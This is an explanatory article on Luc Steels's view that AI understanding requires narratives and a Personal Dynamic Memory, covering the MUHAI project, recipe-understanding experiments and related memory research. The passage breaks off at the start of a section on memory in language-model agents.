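# Luc Steels on narratives and personal dynamic memory as the basis of understanding in AI

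## What Steels proposed and the problem he wanted to solve

Luc Steels is a Belgian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). He holds that an AI system understands an experience only if it can build a coherent account of what happened and why, and fit that account into a memory of its own past. He calls the account a narrative and the memory a Personal Dynamic Memory. He proposed the idea in *Personal Dynamic Memories are Necessary to Deal with Meaning and Understanding* (2020) to answer the complaint that AI systems of the time scored well on benchmarks but could not explain themselves, take advice or understand what their users wanted.

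By then he had spent some forty years in the field and had worked in most areas of it. He became a professor in Brussels in 1983 and founded an AI laboratory there. His group first built expert systems, programs that use knowledge from human specialists to reason and give advice in a narrow technical field. From about 1986 it also built behaviour-based robots, which react directly to their sensors and do little planning. In 1996, according to ICREA's profile *Luc Steels*, he founded the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris. Over the next two decades his teams in both cities ran "language games", in which robots without a shared vocabulary invent words for what they see and keep the words that work. The 2020 proposal draws on all of this. Expert systems could show their reasoning, because people had written it down, but they had no contact with the world, which the behaviour-based robots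 had without any reasoning to show. In the language games, robots developed categories and words through a shared task.

Steels calls the six-page paper a position paper, and it reports no experiment. He wrote it for a one-day online workshop at the European Conference on AI, on 4 September 2020. The organisers started from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, according to NeHuAI's *1st International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI* (2020). Steels thought that such guidelines and better interfaces were valuable but would not be enough, and that the technology itself had to change.

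### Numerical and symbolic AI

Numerical (or subsymbolic) AI turns a problem into numbers and learns patterns from data. Neural networks are the main example. A network consists of layers of nodes, and each node weighs the numbers it receives and passes on a new number. *AI at a Crossroads*, an essay Steels wrote for general readers, gives the example of a robot that should turn towards light. A node takes the reading from the light sensor on the robot's right side and speeds up the left motor, which turns the robot to the right. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It goes through a very large set of inputs and desired outputs and adjusts the weights bit by bit to reduce the error. Networks can process language in the same way once words are turned into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that captures the contexts in which a word occurs, so words that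 occur in similar contexts get similar lists.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and relations and reasons over them with rules. For example, a symbolic route planner stores streets and landmarks as labelled points and their spatial relations as labelled links, then searches the links for a path. A person can read the result and see why the program produced that path, and can correct the program by adding one new fact, whereas correcting a neural network usually takes many examples.

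The route planner has its own weakness, the symbol grounding problem. Its symbol for "bridge" is linked only to other symbols, such as those for "river" and "road", so the program could not pick out a bridge in a photograph. Steels connects the problem with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. Numerical methods help because they start from sensor readings, but Steels adds that the categories must matter to the agent, which success at prediction does not guarantee. He illustrates this with traffic lights in the opening chapter of *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI* (Blin, Morbiato and colleagues, 2022), a volume he edited. The colors matter because red means stop and green means go, and drivers in Japan go on green even though the light there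 looks rather blue.

The frame problem, as Steels uses the term, is about exceptions. Whoever writes down rules for the real world can describe the normal case and never gets to the end of the abnormal ones. Take the rule that people become adults in law at eighteen. In Scotland, Steels notes, the age is sixteen, and in Belgium someone who marries before eighteen counts as an adult from then on. A program that reasons strictly from its rules goes wrong at the first exception its author forgot. (John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who introduced the term in 1969, meant something narrower: the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged.)

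Steels concludes that AI needs a hybrid of the two approaches, plus something neither has supplied. He still objects to a field with a single method. A book by Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, which his former university VUB announced in January 2026, argues that different research traditions in AI should exist side by side (VUB, 2026).

### Six demands on AI that works with people

By human-centric AI Steels means AI that works with people and extends their abilities instead of replacing them. He asks six things of it:

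1. It should be aware of its users' goals and intentions, and give human goals precedence, instead of going only by patterns in past behaviour.
2. It should explain its reasoning, and how it learns, in terms that people can follow.
3. It should take advice. McCarthy had proposed a program of this kind, the Advice Taker, in 1958.
4. It should communicate naturally, which for Steels means using what human language expresses as well as its grammar.
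5. It should reflect on itself. A second layer of the system keeps track of its decisions, catches failures and repairs them. An extension of the same layer models what other agents want, know and fail to know.
6. It should meet the ethical standards that society expects of people and organisations.

Steels wrote in 2022 that all of these demands point towards AI built on meaning. He defines a meaning as a distinction relevant to how an agent deals with its surroundings, including other agents. He does not discuss the demands one by one, but most of them are easy to link to meaning. An explanation helps only if it is in terms the listener also uses, and a picture that highlights the pixels behind a decision is not. A program cannot use advice about "regular customers" if it has nothing corresponding to a customer. A system can hardly model people's motives without some way of representing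 a motive.

The sixth demand fits less well. A system could understand perfectly what a person wants and why, and still treat that person badly, as con artists do with their victims. Hard moral cases probably require understanding, but understanding will not make a system behave well, and Steels says little in his paper about what would.

### Two cases of harm

In the 2022 chapter, Steels added two real incidents, each in a footnote. Both accounts are broadly accurate, but one supports his argument more strongly than the other.

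The first concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When a ten-year-old asked for a challenge, Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. The child's mother posted the answer on Twitter on 26 December 2021, The Jerusalem Post reported. Alexa had taken the description from an article that a local news site published in January 2020 to warn parents. The article called the challenge "disturbing" and told readers not to attempt it, according to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*.

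Steels's footnote leaves this out, though it strengthens his case. The software found a passage that matched the request but did not take into account why it was written. Amazon said it had acted quickly to fix the error, but the same kind of mistake happened again. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, later found Alexa presenting claims as true and attributing them to Full Fact, which had published them in order to refute them. One was that a facility in Alaska had generated the northern lights. These errors don't prove that Alexa needed a Personal Dynamic Memory, since a much simpler check on the context of a quotation might have been enough to prevent them.

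The other case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Steels writes that an overzealous tax agency and its use of machine learning on private data pushed many families into poverty and forced the government out in 2020, though the cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the tax authorities introduced an algorithm in 2013 to detect incorrect and possibly fraudulent applications. The model had a yes-or-no entry for Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, 2021), and applicants who weren't Dutch citizens got higher risk scores. Officials then penalised families on mere suspicion, and Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) put the number of victims in the tens of thousands.

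That number calls for caution, because the Dutch finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NRC reporting cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Others were harmed, though, and in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for what the children of an affected parent had suffered. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti later put questions to the government about the ruling.

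It is harder to say how much of the damage the algorithm caused. Politico's article opens with a mother, Chermaine Leysner, who received her demand for repayment in 2012, a year before the date Amnesty gives for the algorithm. People decided to count foreign nationality as a risk and to punish on suspicion. A purely symbolic system with the rule "applicants without Dutch citizenship are riskier" would have done the same harm, though the rule would have been easier to see. The scandal is therefore a good argument for the demands about explanation and ethics, but weak evidence that the trouble lies in numerical methods or that software with narratives would have prevented it.

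### Understanding in three parts

Steels defines understanding as a process with three functions. The system:

- reconstructs what an experience means, at several levels from the visible facts to people's motives, and casts this into coherent narratives that explain the events;
- predicts how the experience will go on, and reconstructs what must have happened before;
- integrates the narratives into a Personal Dynamic Memory, an active store that holds some of the original data from past experiences but mostly the narratives the system made of them.

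A narrative in this sense is a reconstruction of an experience from some perspective, usually the agent's own, whether or not anyone tells it as a story.

In the paper's central diagram, analysis turns experiences and data into syntactic and semantic structures, interpretation turns those structures into narratives, and integration puts the narratives into memory. One of Steels's examples is a driver who wonders whether a woman with a pushchair is going to cross the road or has seen the car coming. Here, analysis might identify the woman, the pushchair, the kerb and their positions. Interpretation might then produce a narrative in which she wants to cross and is waiting because of the car, which leads to the prediction that she will step out if the driver slows down. Integration would store the episode with earlier ones involving pedestrians.

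Steels stresses that information also flows downward. Memory guides interpretation, so a driver who once saw a distracted parent walk straight into traffic will read the scene more warily than one who never did. The half-finished narrative also guides analysis. Once the driver suspects that the woman has not noticed the car, he has reason to check where she is looking but not the colour of her coat. With language, the same guidance reduces the number of grammatical readings of a sentence that a program has to try. New experiences can also change how the system stores older ones.

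Steels calls this an architectural skeleton. The diagram names its components but gives no algorithms for them, and it doesn't show where the first narratives come from, when the memory that should guide them is still empty. He considers the organisation of the memory the most critical bottleneck.

The European Union still funded work on it through MUHAI (Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI), which ran from 2020 to 2025 with Steels as scientific coordinator. The official summary, CORDIS's *Human-centric AI that will understand us better*, uses nearly all of his definition but doesn't list prediction as a separate function. The plan was for a memory of more than 10 to 100 billion facts and tests in two areas, everyday know-how and the origins and persistence of social inequality. By 2022 Steels was describing the product of understanding as a "rich model", detailed enough to be used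 for answering questions, giving explanations and planning actions.

### Where Steels would not use AI

Steels drew the practical conclusion in *AI at a Crossroads*, an essay published on the MUHAI blog on 21 January 2021 and earlier on AI4Europe (2020), an online platform for European AI research. He accepts the use of opaque numerical systems to control complicated machines, but objects when such systems decide who gets parole, social housing, credit or a job interview. He writes that a judge considering parole tries to understand the offender's social context and the motive for the crime, and that a good recruiter looks past the surface of a CV to build a picture of the whole person. AI could not construct such narratives, and Steels concludes that until it can, "we should not throw AI into society for applications that touch on human life".

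Steels's ban covers old-fashioned expert systems as well as neural networks. He says in the same essay that symbolic AI has also sidestepped meaning, and that even a program with the whole legal code in it would still need human empathy and common sense to interpret the law. He also takes a flattering view of the people who now make these decisions, since judges and recruiters can build coherent narratives about someone that are unfair or false. The ban lasts only until AI can build narratives of this kind, but the essay offers no test for telling when a system can.

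## How an experience is turned into a narrative

Steels describes narratives as built from meanings, which are distinctions that matter to an agent. Examples include red and green at a traffic light, angry and sad, which call for treating a person differently, and left and right, which people need to follow directions. The task also determines what counts as one object. Someone who only has to recognise a bicycle can treat it as a single object, but a mechanic needs to treat the chain and the brake cable as separate objects.

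### The levels of meaning

Steels sorts the meanings of a scene into levels, using a scheme he adapted from the art historian Erwin Panofsky. Panofsky distinguished factual, expressional, conventional and intrinsic meaning, and Steels adds a social level. A base level of mere appearance lies below these five.

His main example is a poster that French and Belgian schools used for teaching children about daily life. It shows a restaurant in which a waitress brings food to a table with a man, a child and an empty chair. Steels doesn't assign what a viewer notices to the levels one by one, but most of it falls into place easily:

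| Level | What it covers | In the restaurant picture |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Lines, shapes, colours, textures, positions | Patches of colour and the edges between them |
| Factual | Events, who and what takes part in them, and how they relate in time, space and cause | The waitress is approaching with chicken and potatoes, and the child is holding out a plate |
| Expressional | Intentions, interests and moods | The child wants to eat, the man looks content, and the cat at the waitress's feet has its eye on the food |
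| Social | Relations between the people, and their place in a community | The man is probably the child's father, and the two are customers whom the waitress serves |
| Conventional | What a viewer has to have learned from a culture | "Lavabo" on a door means that there is a toilet behind it |
| Intrinsic | Why the experience exists at all | Somebody made the picture so that children would learn to talk about daily life |

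A viewer can also work out things about a person who isn't in the picture. A plate and cutlery are in front of the empty chair, and a napkin hangs over it, so a third person must have been sitting there. The other two look like father and child, so the third person is probably the mother. The door marked "lavabo" suggests that she went to the toilet while waiting for the meal. The viewer can then predict that she will come back, sit down and start eating.

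These guesses aren't equally well supported. The napkin is strong evidence for a third diner, but the guess that she is the mother rests only on a general idea of what families are like, since an aunt would have left the same napkin. Steels explains such guesses with frames, which are data structures for typical objects or situations. A frame has slots to fill and default values for any the evidence doesn't fill. He admits that defaults sometimes override what is plainly visible.

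A narrative connects the levels from a particular perspective. For example, one person may see a gesture as aggressive when the person who made it was defending herself.

### Facts, plot and telling

In his opening chapter in Blin and colleagues (2022), Steels divides a narrative into three parts, a distinction he takes from narratology, the study of how narratives work. The fabula is the set of facts, the plot selects and frames those facts from some viewpoint, and the narration presents the result as a text, a film or a painting. *The Proof is in the Almond Cookies* (van Trijp, Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) illustrates perspective with a football match in which a small nation knocks a favourite out of the World Cup. The winning team's supporters praise its courage and efficient counter-attacks, while the losing side complains of "anti-football". In Steels's terms, the two sides' accounts have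 the same fabula but different plots.

A reader or viewer starts from the narration and has to work back to the other two. This leads to a paradox called the hermeneutic circle, in which understanding the whole requires understanding the parts, and understanding the parts requires understanding the whole. Steels's answer is to go round the circle several times, improving the guess on each pass. He demonstrates this on Caravaggio's 1602 painting of the arrest of Christ. A viewer first sees one man embracing another, and men in armour beside them. That suggests an arrest and, to anyone who knows the gospels, the arrest of Jesus, which makes the man kissing him Judas. With this hypothesis, the viewer can return to a detail that made little sense before, a man with a lantern at the right. He could be the apostle Peter, but in the gospels Peter cuts off a servant's ear at this point, and nobody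 in the painting is doing so. Steels therefore rejects Peter and accepts that the man is Caravaggio himself, an identification based on known portraits.

For the same reason, Steels thinks a program for understanding can't be a pipeline in which each stage finishes before the next starts. The process ends at narrative closure, the philosopher Noël Carroll's term for the point at which a narrative has answered the questions it raised.

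### One line of a recipe, step by step

The program that Steels and his colleagues built for this reads a recipe for almond cookies, with seven ingredients and eight instructions. Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke had worked out the case study. Recipes leave out a great deal. "Mix thoroughly" has no object, and the fifth instruction refers to "the dough", which no earlier line mentions. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation for State Probing* (2025) notes that recipes almost never explicitly describe how ingredients change during cooking. Human cooks work these changes out for themselves.

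Steels, Verheyen and van Trijp (2022), in *An Experiment in Measuring Understanding*, treat understanding as raising questions and finding answers. A question is a variable, such as "which bowl?", and its answer is the entity that the program binds to it, such as bowl number 75, with a degree of certainty. Frames supply the constraints. The frame for a bowl has slots for its contents, its size and whether someone has used it, and each slot raises a question about any particular bowl. Together, the frames, variables and entities form a narrative network. Steels had proposed a forerunner in *Transient Narrative Networks for Interpreting Multi-Modal Text*, using a painting by Luc Tuymans as the example.

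Four sources of knowledge add to the network:

- Language, meaning a lexicon and a grammar that match patterns of words to meanings.
- The ontology, which is the inventory of frames with their default values.
- The discourse model, which keeps track of things that the text has mentioned or an action has produced, so that later phrases can refer to them.
- Mental simulation, which works out what each action changes in a model of the kitchen. It is qualitative: a bowl goes from empty to full, without any physics of pouring.

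The experiments leave out memory of past episodes.

In *Quantifying the contribution of different knowledge sources in narrative-based text understanding*, Steels and Verheyen (2022) trace how the program processes the first ingredient, "226 grams butter, room temperature". The program starts with a model kitchen that has butter in the fridge and clean bowls in a cabinet.

1. "226 grams butter" raises seven questions. Three have answers in the phrase itself: the quantity is 226, the unit is grams and the ingredient is butter. The other four come from an operation called fetch-and-proportion. They ask for the state of the kitchen before and after the operation, the container to use, and the portion of butter that results.
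2. "Room temperature" raises six more. The program answers two at once, with the number 18 and the unit degrees Celsius. The remaining four belong to the operation of warming: what goes in, what comes out, and the kitchen before and after.
3. The grammar links the two phrases. The butter to be warmed is the butter just fetched, and the kitchen before warming is the kitchen after fetching. Four questions become two, which leaves eleven in all, six of them open.
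4. The discourse model supplies the kitchen at the start. Mental simulation does the rest: it finds the butter, takes an unused bowl, puts it on the countertop, weighs out a slice and places the slice in the bowl. It then creates a new state of the same butter, now at 18 degrees.

Later lines build on this. The first instruction is to beat "the butter" and "the sugar", and the program finds these portions in the discourse model, already in their bowls.

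The operations can also run in other directions. Van Trijp and colleagues explain that if a human cook has already measured out the sugar, the program can use fetch-and-proportion to check the amount against the recipe or to infer what the cook did. This would be useful in an assistant, since people who are cooking often act without waiting for instructions.

### What the counts mean

The two 2022 papers give the number of questions and answers for the whole recipe. The first is from July, and the second covers a later version of the program.

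| Source | Questions, July | Answers, July | Questions, later | Answers, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 159 | 77 | 159 | 47 |
| Ontology | 141 | 102 | 153 | 115 |
| Discourse model | 37 | 25 | 31 | 62 |
| Mental simulation | 0 | 80 | 1 | 120 |
| Total | 337 | 284 | 344 | 344 |

In the later version, almost half of the questions come from the words of the recipe, but only about one in seven of the answers do. More answers come from mental simulation than from any other source, and its share grows once the recipe moves from ingredients to instructions. This is decent evidence for Steels's view that a text contains only a fraction of what a reader needs to understand it.

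The exact shares are less reliable. Between the two versions, the answers from language fell from 77 to 47 and those from the discourse model more than doubled, although the recipe stayed the same. The figures depend on where a programmer puts a piece of knowledge. For example, the program gets the meaning of room temperature, 18 degrees, from a grammatical construction, although it is a fact about the world. The totals also leave out about 400 slots that had default values.

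Both papers report narrative closure, although the July version leaves 53 questions open. Steels and colleagues explain that these questions are about what to do with the used bowls, and that they stay open because the program has no step for cleaning up. They still count the narrative as closed because the baking tray contains the desired cookies. Steels and Verheyen say more generally that closure requires answers to all "critical" questions, especially the main one of how to make almond cookies.

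It is sensible to answer only the critical questions, since no reader settles every detail, but here the researchers decided which questions were critical. According to the July paper, the program also lacks the common-sense knowledge that someone should take the tray out of the oven and let the cookies cool, which a cook might consider critical.

The bigger limits are that the experiments cover one recipe and that the team designed all the frames for it by hand. Van Trijp and colleagues report that the grammar has 56 constructions, also coded by hand. Neither of the 2022 papers compares the program with another system, so they don't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. The main measure also counts answers without checking whether they are correct. A program that bound every variable to the wrong bowl would get a full score, although the simulated cooking would probably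 go wrong at some point and reveal the error. Steels and colleagues list other possible measures, including how much of the outcome conflicts with the ontology and how many entities have no link to anything real, but they do not apply them. Steels and Verheyen reasonably call their work "just a first tiny step".

### Later tests on recipes

Nevens and others from the consortium partly addressed this in 2024 by releasing a benchmark of 30 English recipes. As van Trijp and colleagues describe it, each recipe comes with a correct plan of basic cooking operations, and a simulated kitchen runs whatever plan a system produces. The scores measure how closely the plan matches the correct one, whether it reaches the required goals, how close the resulting dish is to the intended one, and how long the cooking takes. The benchmark measures correctness and allows different systems to compete, but van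 Trijp and colleagues give no scores for their own program on the 30 recipes. They say they are still working on learning the grammar automatically so that the approach can scale.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *SIMMER*. They had six models write step-by-step plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 17 plans without an error, GPT-5.4 wrote 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11. Some errors stopped the cooking at once, such as having the cook grab an egg while already holding a bowl. Others went unnoticed until the end. One plan by GPT-5.4 had the cook handle raw bacon and then bread with unwashed hands, and leave the stove on. The standard is strict enough that many home cooks would fail it. For example, it expects the cook to wash dirty eggshells before cracking them.

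The scores rose sharply when Lu and colleagues told the models to predict what each action would change and check for hazards before committing to it. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote 54 error-free plans and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 52. Their successors, which are already out, may well do better.

The result supports Steels's claim that understanding a recipe takes mental simulation as well as knowledge of language. But it also counts against his approach, because the models did this simulation in text when prompted, and nobody had to write frames for them. Lu and colleagues also tried a method in which a language model translates the task into a formal language for a conventional planning program. It failed on all 100 tasks. The hard part is still turning ordinary text into formal operations, the step for which Steels's colleagues wrote their grammar by hand.

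Models do better when they only have to answer questions about food. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of culinary reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 81.4% right, while five people who answered a sample of the questions averaged about 87%.

### Coherent and false

Steels acknowledges that a narrative can be coherent, answer every question and still be false. In his 2022 chapter, he places narratives on a scale of veracity and says that people make up half-fictional ones when they lack facts but still want some control over what happens. His example is Covid conspiracy theories, which he calls harmful to those who believe them.

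A good conspiracy theory does very well by the measure used for the cookies, because it raises many questions and answers them all. It could also do well on the five qualities by which Steels, in a later chapter of Blin and colleagues, judges the interpretation of an artwork. The interpretation should be coherent, refer to identifiable things, form a single whole, fit what the interpreter already knows, and bear on the questions the interpreter had. Steels does not include truth among the five, which is reasonable for paintings but would be dangerous in a system that advises a parole board.

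Recipes avoid most of the problem, since a cook who follows a false recipe soon discovers the error. Steels calls a cooking robot's model of its kitchen a "digital twin", which has to track reality closely, and contrasts it with narrative models, which interpret people's intentions and motives. The almond-cookie recipe involves no people whose motives need interpreting, so the program works almost entirely at the factual level. It could not have worked out where the mother in the restaurant went, and it is even further from explaining why someone committed a crime, where a false story may never be refuted.

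## What the personal memory stores and how it changes

The almond-cookie program could have processed the recipe a hundred times without drawing on an earlier batch. A human cook who has burned a tray of cookies will watch the oven more closely the next time. Steels wants the Personal Dynamic Memory to let AI systems use past experience in the same way.

### From one experience to the next

Steels describes what the memory should do but doesn't follow a single episode through it, so a made-up example may help. Suppose a kitchen assistant helps someone bake cookies, and the cookies burn.

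The assistant first has to decide what to keep. The memory is meant to hold mostly narratives and the "webs of meanings" behind them, so the assistant might keep the explanation that the cookies burned because this oven runs hot, and discard most of the video. Steels warns against blindly storing everything an experience produces, such as complete sensor recordings and the data from every mental simulation, because that would waste energy and slow down retrieval.

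A month later the same person makes shortbread, and the assistant has to find the cookie episode among thousands of others. Steels proposes using frames for this. A frame includes cues for quickly recognising when it applies, and it can prime other frames, preparing them for events that usually follow. The frame for mixing dough could prime the frame for baking, and with it the memory of the burned cookies, before the person turns on the oven.

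The assistant then uses the old episode to fill a gap in the new one. The shortbread recipe gives a temperature but doesn't account for this particular oven, so the assistant suggests a lower setting. Afterwards it stores the new narrative with a link to the old one.

Now suppose a thermometer shows that the oven was accurate all along, and the cookies burned because the tray was on the top shelf. The assistant should correct its explanation of the earlier episode too. Steels calls the memory "dynamic" because storing something new can change what is already there, whereas the contents of an ordinary computer memory stay as they are. He also wants the memory to forget, or never store, facts and narratives that no longer matter, such as which bowl held the sugar a year earlier.

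The correction works only if the assistant stored the tray's position, which seemed irrelevant when the oven appeared to be the cause. If the memory holds only interpretations, the assistant has little chance of detecting that they were wrong. Steels allows for keeping some original data but doesn't explain how to choose it, and it is hard to predict which details a later correction will need.

"Personal" means that each agent builds its memory from its own history. In his opening chapter for *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, the 2022 volume he edited, Steels notes that AI researchers assume knowledge graphs, large networks of linked facts, are the same for everyone. He expects future systems to acquire their own memories and form opinions that may differ from those of other AI systems and of humans. This has both benefits and drawbacks for AI that is supposed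 to serve people. One drawback is that two assistants with different histories could give the same user opposite advice, even if each could explain its advice well.

### Where the ideas come from

Steels acknowledges that most of these ideas are old. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in the 1930s that people reconstruct what they remember. When his British participants retold a Native American story, they changed it to fit what they were used to, for example by turning canoes into boats. Bartlett explained this with schemas, organised expectations built from past experience. Marvin Minsky brought the idea into AI in 1975 under the name "frames". Two years later, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson added scripts, which are frames for familiar sequences of events. With a restaurant script, a program can infer that a customer ate, even if the story mentions only the order and the bill.

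Steels takes the distinction between semantic and episodic memory from the psychologist Endel Tulving. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as that ovens get hot, and episodic memory holds particular events in a person's life, such as burning cookies last month. A Personal Dynamic Memory needs both. Van Trijp and colleagues explicitly include an agent's grammar and ontology in it, along with past experiences and narratives.

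It is less clear whether episodic memory or general knowledge comes first. Anderson (2015), in *From Episodic Memory to Narrative in a Cognitive Architecture*, points to evidence that people have some ability with narratives before they acquire many scripts and schemas. Narrative ability may therefore begin with episodic memory and draw on general knowledge later. If so, an agent with an empty memory could start from plain sequences of events and form its frames as it goes along. Steels's colleagues wrote the cookie program's frames by hand, so their work doesn't test this.

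The word "dynamic" comes from Schank, whose story programs Searle targeted in his Chinese Room argument. Steels dates Schank's proposals to the late 1980s, but the book *Dynamic Memory* first appeared in 1982. In it, Schank argued that people reorganise their memory when their expectations fail. For example, when a restaurant visit departs from the expected script, people store the exception where a similar surprise will bring it back to mind.

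This led to case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza, whose 1994 survey Steels cites, described a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it if it fails, and retain the result. Kristian Hammond's CHEF (1986), an early program of this kind, worked on recipes. It planned a stir-fry of beef and broccoli by changing a recipe for beef and green beans. In simulation the broccoli went soggy because the beef gave off liquid. CHEF identified the cause, changed the plan so that the two cooked separately, and stored the new recipe under the problem it avoided, so that a later request with the same risk would retrieve it.

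CHEF covered one style of cooking and relied on hand-written knowledge, so it was hardly a general memory. But it had a definite procedure for indexing and retrieving past experiences, which the 2020 paper lacks.

### A memory that keeps every event

Ladislau Bölöni, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, made nearly the opposite choice from Steels in Xapagy, a program for following and telling stories that he describes in *Shadows and Headless Shadows* (2012). Xapagy's only memory is a raw record of events. It has no frames or scripts, and it never turns its records into general rules.

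Xapagy keeps the current characters and events in a small working memory. Past events that resemble them become their "shadows", and a shadow grows stronger when more of it matches, for instance when the participants match as well as the action. The program then finds what followed those past events, replaces the old characters with the present ones, and adds up the support for each possible continuation. Bölöni calls such a continuation a headless shadow, since nothing in the present corresponds to it yet. He tried this on Little Red Riding Hood. When the girl is about to leave for the forest, the strongest prediction was, correctly, that she would pick up the basket, while the third strongest placed her mother in Grandma's house.

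The same mechanism can infer an event that a story skipped, based on what usually came before. So Xapagy predicts, fills gaps and recalls without any general knowledge of how stories go. Bölöni admits that this replaces the work of writing rules with the work of supplying stories. Xapagy can do without a rule about hungry predators only if it has read enough stories with predators in them.

His "raw" record also contains some interpretation. The stories enter Xapagy in a simplified language, with a sentence such as "The girl / hits / the wolf" for each event, so somebody has already decided what happened and who took part. Steels warns mainly against storing sensor recordings and every by-product of interpretation, which Xapagy doesn't do. He and Steels disagree more about whether a memory needs general structures on top of its episodes.

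Bölöni's program, Xapagy, also shows that memories can drift even if nobody rewrites them. Once Xapagy has inserted an inferred event into a story, it can no longer separate that event from the rest. It also stores each retelling as a new series of events, which influence later recalls. After many retellings, the program may reproduce its own earlier version instead of the original. This is close to what Bartlett found in people, and such drift would be a serious fault in an assistant that has to remember what a doctor said.

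Bölöni gives examples and no measurements, so his paper doesn't settle whether Steels is right that a memory which keeps everything becomes too slow.

### What the 2020 paper leaves open

Steels says that the organisation of the memory is unsolved. He argues that a linear list of facts is inadequate because the system needs larger structures to keep inference manageable, handle exceptions and reach the right experiences quickly. He offers frames as a starting point, but they were forty-five years old by then, and he gives no algorithm for deciding which past narrative is relevant, how to merge a new one with the old, or when to forget. In his conclusion, he lists these as things researchers need to understand much better.

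He is less consistent about computing power. In his review of earlier work, he writes that computational complexity "can be considered to be solved", because existing systems can store up to 100 billion triples and draw inferences from them fast enough for interactive use. A triple is a minimal statement made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "butter – is in – fridge". In the conclusion, though, he includes solving problems of computational complexity in "the big challenge for AI".

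The conclusion is closer to the truth. Fast inference over billions of triples shows that a computer can store facts and apply fixed rules to them. Finding the one memory of burned cookies that matters for today's shortbread is a different problem, because the number of possible comparisons grows with every stored episode and no fixed rule defines similarity.

### What MUHAI built

By the time the MUHAI project ended in 2025, it had a software library called CANVAS, and its memory differed from the one Steels had proposed. According to the project's final report, CORDIS's *Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, the Personal Dynamic Memory in the cooking work has two components. One holds common-sense and encyclopedic knowledge, and the other is a model of the current situation. As the system reads a recipe, a physics-based cooking simulation queries and updates both components.

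This design is useful, but it consists mostly of general knowledge and a working memory. Neither component is an archive of narratives from past experiences, which is central to the 2020 definition. Van Trijp and colleagues use the term in a similar way when they describe their recipe program. In this memory, the program builds the plot of the current recipe and keeps track of the things it can refer to, which they compare to characters from earlier scenes who are still present.

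Two features come closer to learning from the past. When CANVAS goes through a recipe a second time, it can use the timings from its earlier simulations to reorder the steps and avoid unnecessary waiting, much as a cook learns to turn on the oven before mixing. CORDIS gives no figures for the time saved, and reusing timings for the same recipe is much easier than recognising that one experience is relevant to a different one. Van Trijp and colleagues also explain that their planning software can bundle recurring sequences of operations and store them for later plans, which is a memory of methods more than of episodes.

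The project also produced what it called a social memory. MUHAI's *Milestone 9* describes two public knowledge graphs, one built from tweets about inequality and one from research articles on socioeconomic history and health inequality. These graphs record public debate and scholarship rather than any agent's own experience.

### Two agents and a postcard

Four researchers in Belgium with ties to the consortium demonstrated the "personal" part of the idea more clearly in *The Candide Model* (Van Eecke, Verheyen and colleagues, 2023). Each of their agents has a memory of facts and if-then rules, written in the logic programming language Prolog. Two agents read the sentence "Sam sent Robin a postcard" and must answer what Robin received from Sam. Both believe that what people send arrives if the post is running, and that the post runs unless there is a general strike. They disagree only about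 whether there is a strike. The agent that believes there is no strike answers "a postcard". The other cannot prove that Robin received anything.

In this model, a narrative is the chain of reasoning behind an answer, in effect a proof. A person can read it to see exactly where the two agents' reasoning differs. An agent can also withdraw a conclusion when its beliefs change. If the second agent learned that the strike was over, it would give the same answer as the first.

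In the postcard example, both agents turn the sentence into the same representation, with Sam as sender and Robin as recipient, and their beliefs affect only the conclusions they draw from it. Van Eecke and colleagues say that the memory can also guide the analysis of the language itself, but the example doesn't test this. They wrote the agents' beliefs by hand. Their definition gives every belief a score for how certain the agent is, but the program doesn't yet include these scores.

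They also deliberately make no formal distinction between facts and opinions. In another example, an agent that believes vaccines cause autism hears experts recommend vaccination and decides against it. They count its narrative as justified because it follows from the agent's beliefs. This is a sensible way to model why people disagree, but an assistant that gives medical advice would need to record where each belief came from. In *Personal Agents and Conversational Memory*, An and Gentile describe preliminary work at IBM that uses knowledge graphs to structure what an agent learns about its user in conversation and to trace the source of that information.

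None of this work measures how much a Personal Dynamic Memory helps. The cookie experiments left out past episodes, the Candide paper compares two memories with each other, and MUHAI's final report doesn't compare results with and without one. In CORDIS's list of the project's publications, only Steels's 2020 paper names the personal memory in its title, though a paper with another title could include such a comparison. The obvious experiment was to have one system work through, say, fifty recipes with its memory and another without, and see whether the first got better. If anyone in the project had run it with a good result, the final report would probably have mentioned it.

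### Memory in language-model agents

Researchers have run roughly this kind of experiment with language models. A language model doesn't normally remember earlier conversations, so developers attach an external store and feed relevant parts of it back to the model.

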